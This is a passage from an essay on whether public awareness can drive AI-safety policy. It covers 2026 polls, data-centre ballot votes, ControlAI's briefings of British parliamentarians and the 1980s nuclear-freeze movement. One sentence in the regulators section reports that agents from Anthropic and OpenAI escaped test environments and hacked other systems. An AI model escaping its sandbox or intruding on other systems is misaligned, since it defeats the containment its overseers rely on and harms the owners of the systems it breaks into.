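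Voters who do care may also ask for something other than protection against a takeover. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll in which most Americans worried that AI would act by itself to hurt people, yet very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the US had to develop it faster than China. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% cared more about safe development than about staying ahead of the rest of the world. These results are compatible because only the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had to choose between the two goals, but politicians can cite whichever poll suits them.

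In July, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither Democrats nor Republicans on AI, by far the highest share for any of the poll's 12 issues. This could help campaigners, because both parties can still compete for these voters. But 54% of voters backing Democrats called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. If concern keeps growing mainly among liberals, a more aware public could turn AI safety into a partisan cause, which would make a lasting law harder to pass.

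### What regulators and voters did in 2026

The clearest official action in 2026 came from regulators, and it followed incidents. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents. In December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of the same two companies. Both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

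Both regulators were using powers they already had. The American one can investigate any unfair or deceptive business practice. The European one has an AI law that passed in 2024, when only about 15% of the Observatory's American participants named AI. Public concern may have made the officials bolder, but they would have had good reason to investigate a break-in even if voters had never heard of superintelligence.

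Congress, which depends much more directly on voters, had done little by late September. Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right had both called for federal action, but the House was in recess until November. President Trump rejected a Sanders bill that would have banned the development of superintelligence, saying that America should lead the race. Two months is far too short to conclude that public pressure doesn't work, but Congress can evidently put off a policy that has 86% support but is a low priority.

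Voters did act against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, by CNBC's count. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) had already reported that seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked politicians supporting local construction and only 8% liked it. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns, and both won, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

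This looks like the public pressure that the argument predicts, but mostly for reasons other than AI risk. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and earlier CBS News polling linked the hostility to effects on the environment and resources. Opinions of AI mattered too, because voters who thought it did more harm than good also opposed having a data centre in their community. The two motives can't be told apart from the exit polls, and someone who dislikes AI may complain about water use because it is the easiest objection to make.

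These votes probably don't make AI much safer. If a town refuses a data centre, the developer may just build it in another state, and a smaller AI industry with no safety rules could still build something dangerous. If enough places refused, development would slow, which is what many campaigners want. The votes are more encouraging as evidence that Americans will punish politicians over AI when the harm is local and a ballot gives them a simple way to object, though neither condition holds for the risk of extinction.

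### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

An organiser who wants to change laws could skip the public and talk to legislators. ControlAI, a London campaign group, has done this in Britain. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, reported in 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians since late 2024. About a third were from the House of Commons, about a third from the House of Lords, and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She found that very few were up to date on AI, and that writing to strangers to ask for a meeting worked better than she had expected.

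ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a short public statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should pass binding rules for the most powerful systems. More than 100 had done so by December 2025, *The Guardian* reported. The 70 parliamentarians García Martínez briefed would have fitted into one library workshop, but they are a better audience for changing the law than 70 workshop attendees.

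These results are an early step. Westminster alone has more than 1,400 members, and ministers decide most of what reaches a vote. A politician risks very little by signing a statement. The parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the email. There was also no comparison group to show how many would have signed if they had received the statement by post, without a meeting.

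ControlAI could test whether its meetings influence legislators by randomizing whom it invites first. When it has more legislators to invite than its staff can meet in a season, it could invite a random half, then count signatures, speeches and parliamentary questions from both halves before inviting the rest. Political scientists have run similar experiments. Daniel Bergan (2009) reported one in New Hampshire, where campaigners emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators about a bill for smoke-free workplaces. The emails had a substantial effect on how those legislators voted.

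Briefings and mass awareness also depend on each other. A legislator who accepts the argument still has to explain to voters why AI risk deserves time that could go to the cost of living. ControlAI's method is cheaper and easier to measure, but it works best where the public would at least not object.

### Doctors' talks about nuclear war

Lectures and local groups have helped build a mass movement against an extinction-level danger before. In the early 1980s Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott had helped revive, held public meetings in American cities about the medical effects of nuclear war. Speakers told audiences how many people a bomb would kill at once in their own city, how many more it would severely burn, and how few doctors and hospital beds would be left. They said medicine would be almost useless, so the only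 treatment was prevention.

In April 1982 another organisation, Ground Zero, held a week of talks and community meetings in hundreds of towns and on hundreds of campuses. Its founder, Roger Molander, had worked on nuclear policy at the White House. Ground Zero deliberately took no position on what the government should do. The nuclear freeze campaign, by contrast, asked the US and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. More than 150 Vermont towns endorsed the freeze at their annual meetings that March. In June hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York, and in November the freeze won in eight of the nine states that voted on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983.

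The freeze itself never became American policy, and Ronald Reagan won re-election easily in 1984. But he became much keener on negotiating with the Soviet Union, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves.

In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), Lawrence Wittner argues that protest in America and Europe did a great deal to push Reagan towards arms control and away from talk of fighting a nuclear war. The timing helps his case. On 17 April 1982, just before Ground Zero's week of events, Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and told protesters that he was with them.

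Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the real change later and gives more weight to Reagan's own alarm. In autumn 1983 he learned that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations for an attack. He had also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear strike on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. About 100 million Americans saw the film, far more than ever heard a doctor speak about nuclear war. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the movement existed. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose agreement was necessary for the 1987 treaty.

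These accounts can all be partly true. Protest might have made a president who already disliked nuclear weapons say so in public, and a near-disaster might have given him a reason to hurry. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists and doctors with personal access to Soviet leaders also influenced Moscow's arms control decisions, including its pause in nuclear testing. That influence didn't depend on American voters, and it was closer to ControlAI's briefings than to a public lecture.

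The doctors also had advantages that speakers on AI lack. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy a city, and the doctors had no obvious stake in the weapons industry. People who attended a meeting could also vote for the freeze in their own town a few weeks later, whereas the nearest equivalent for AI in 2026 was a vote against a data centre.
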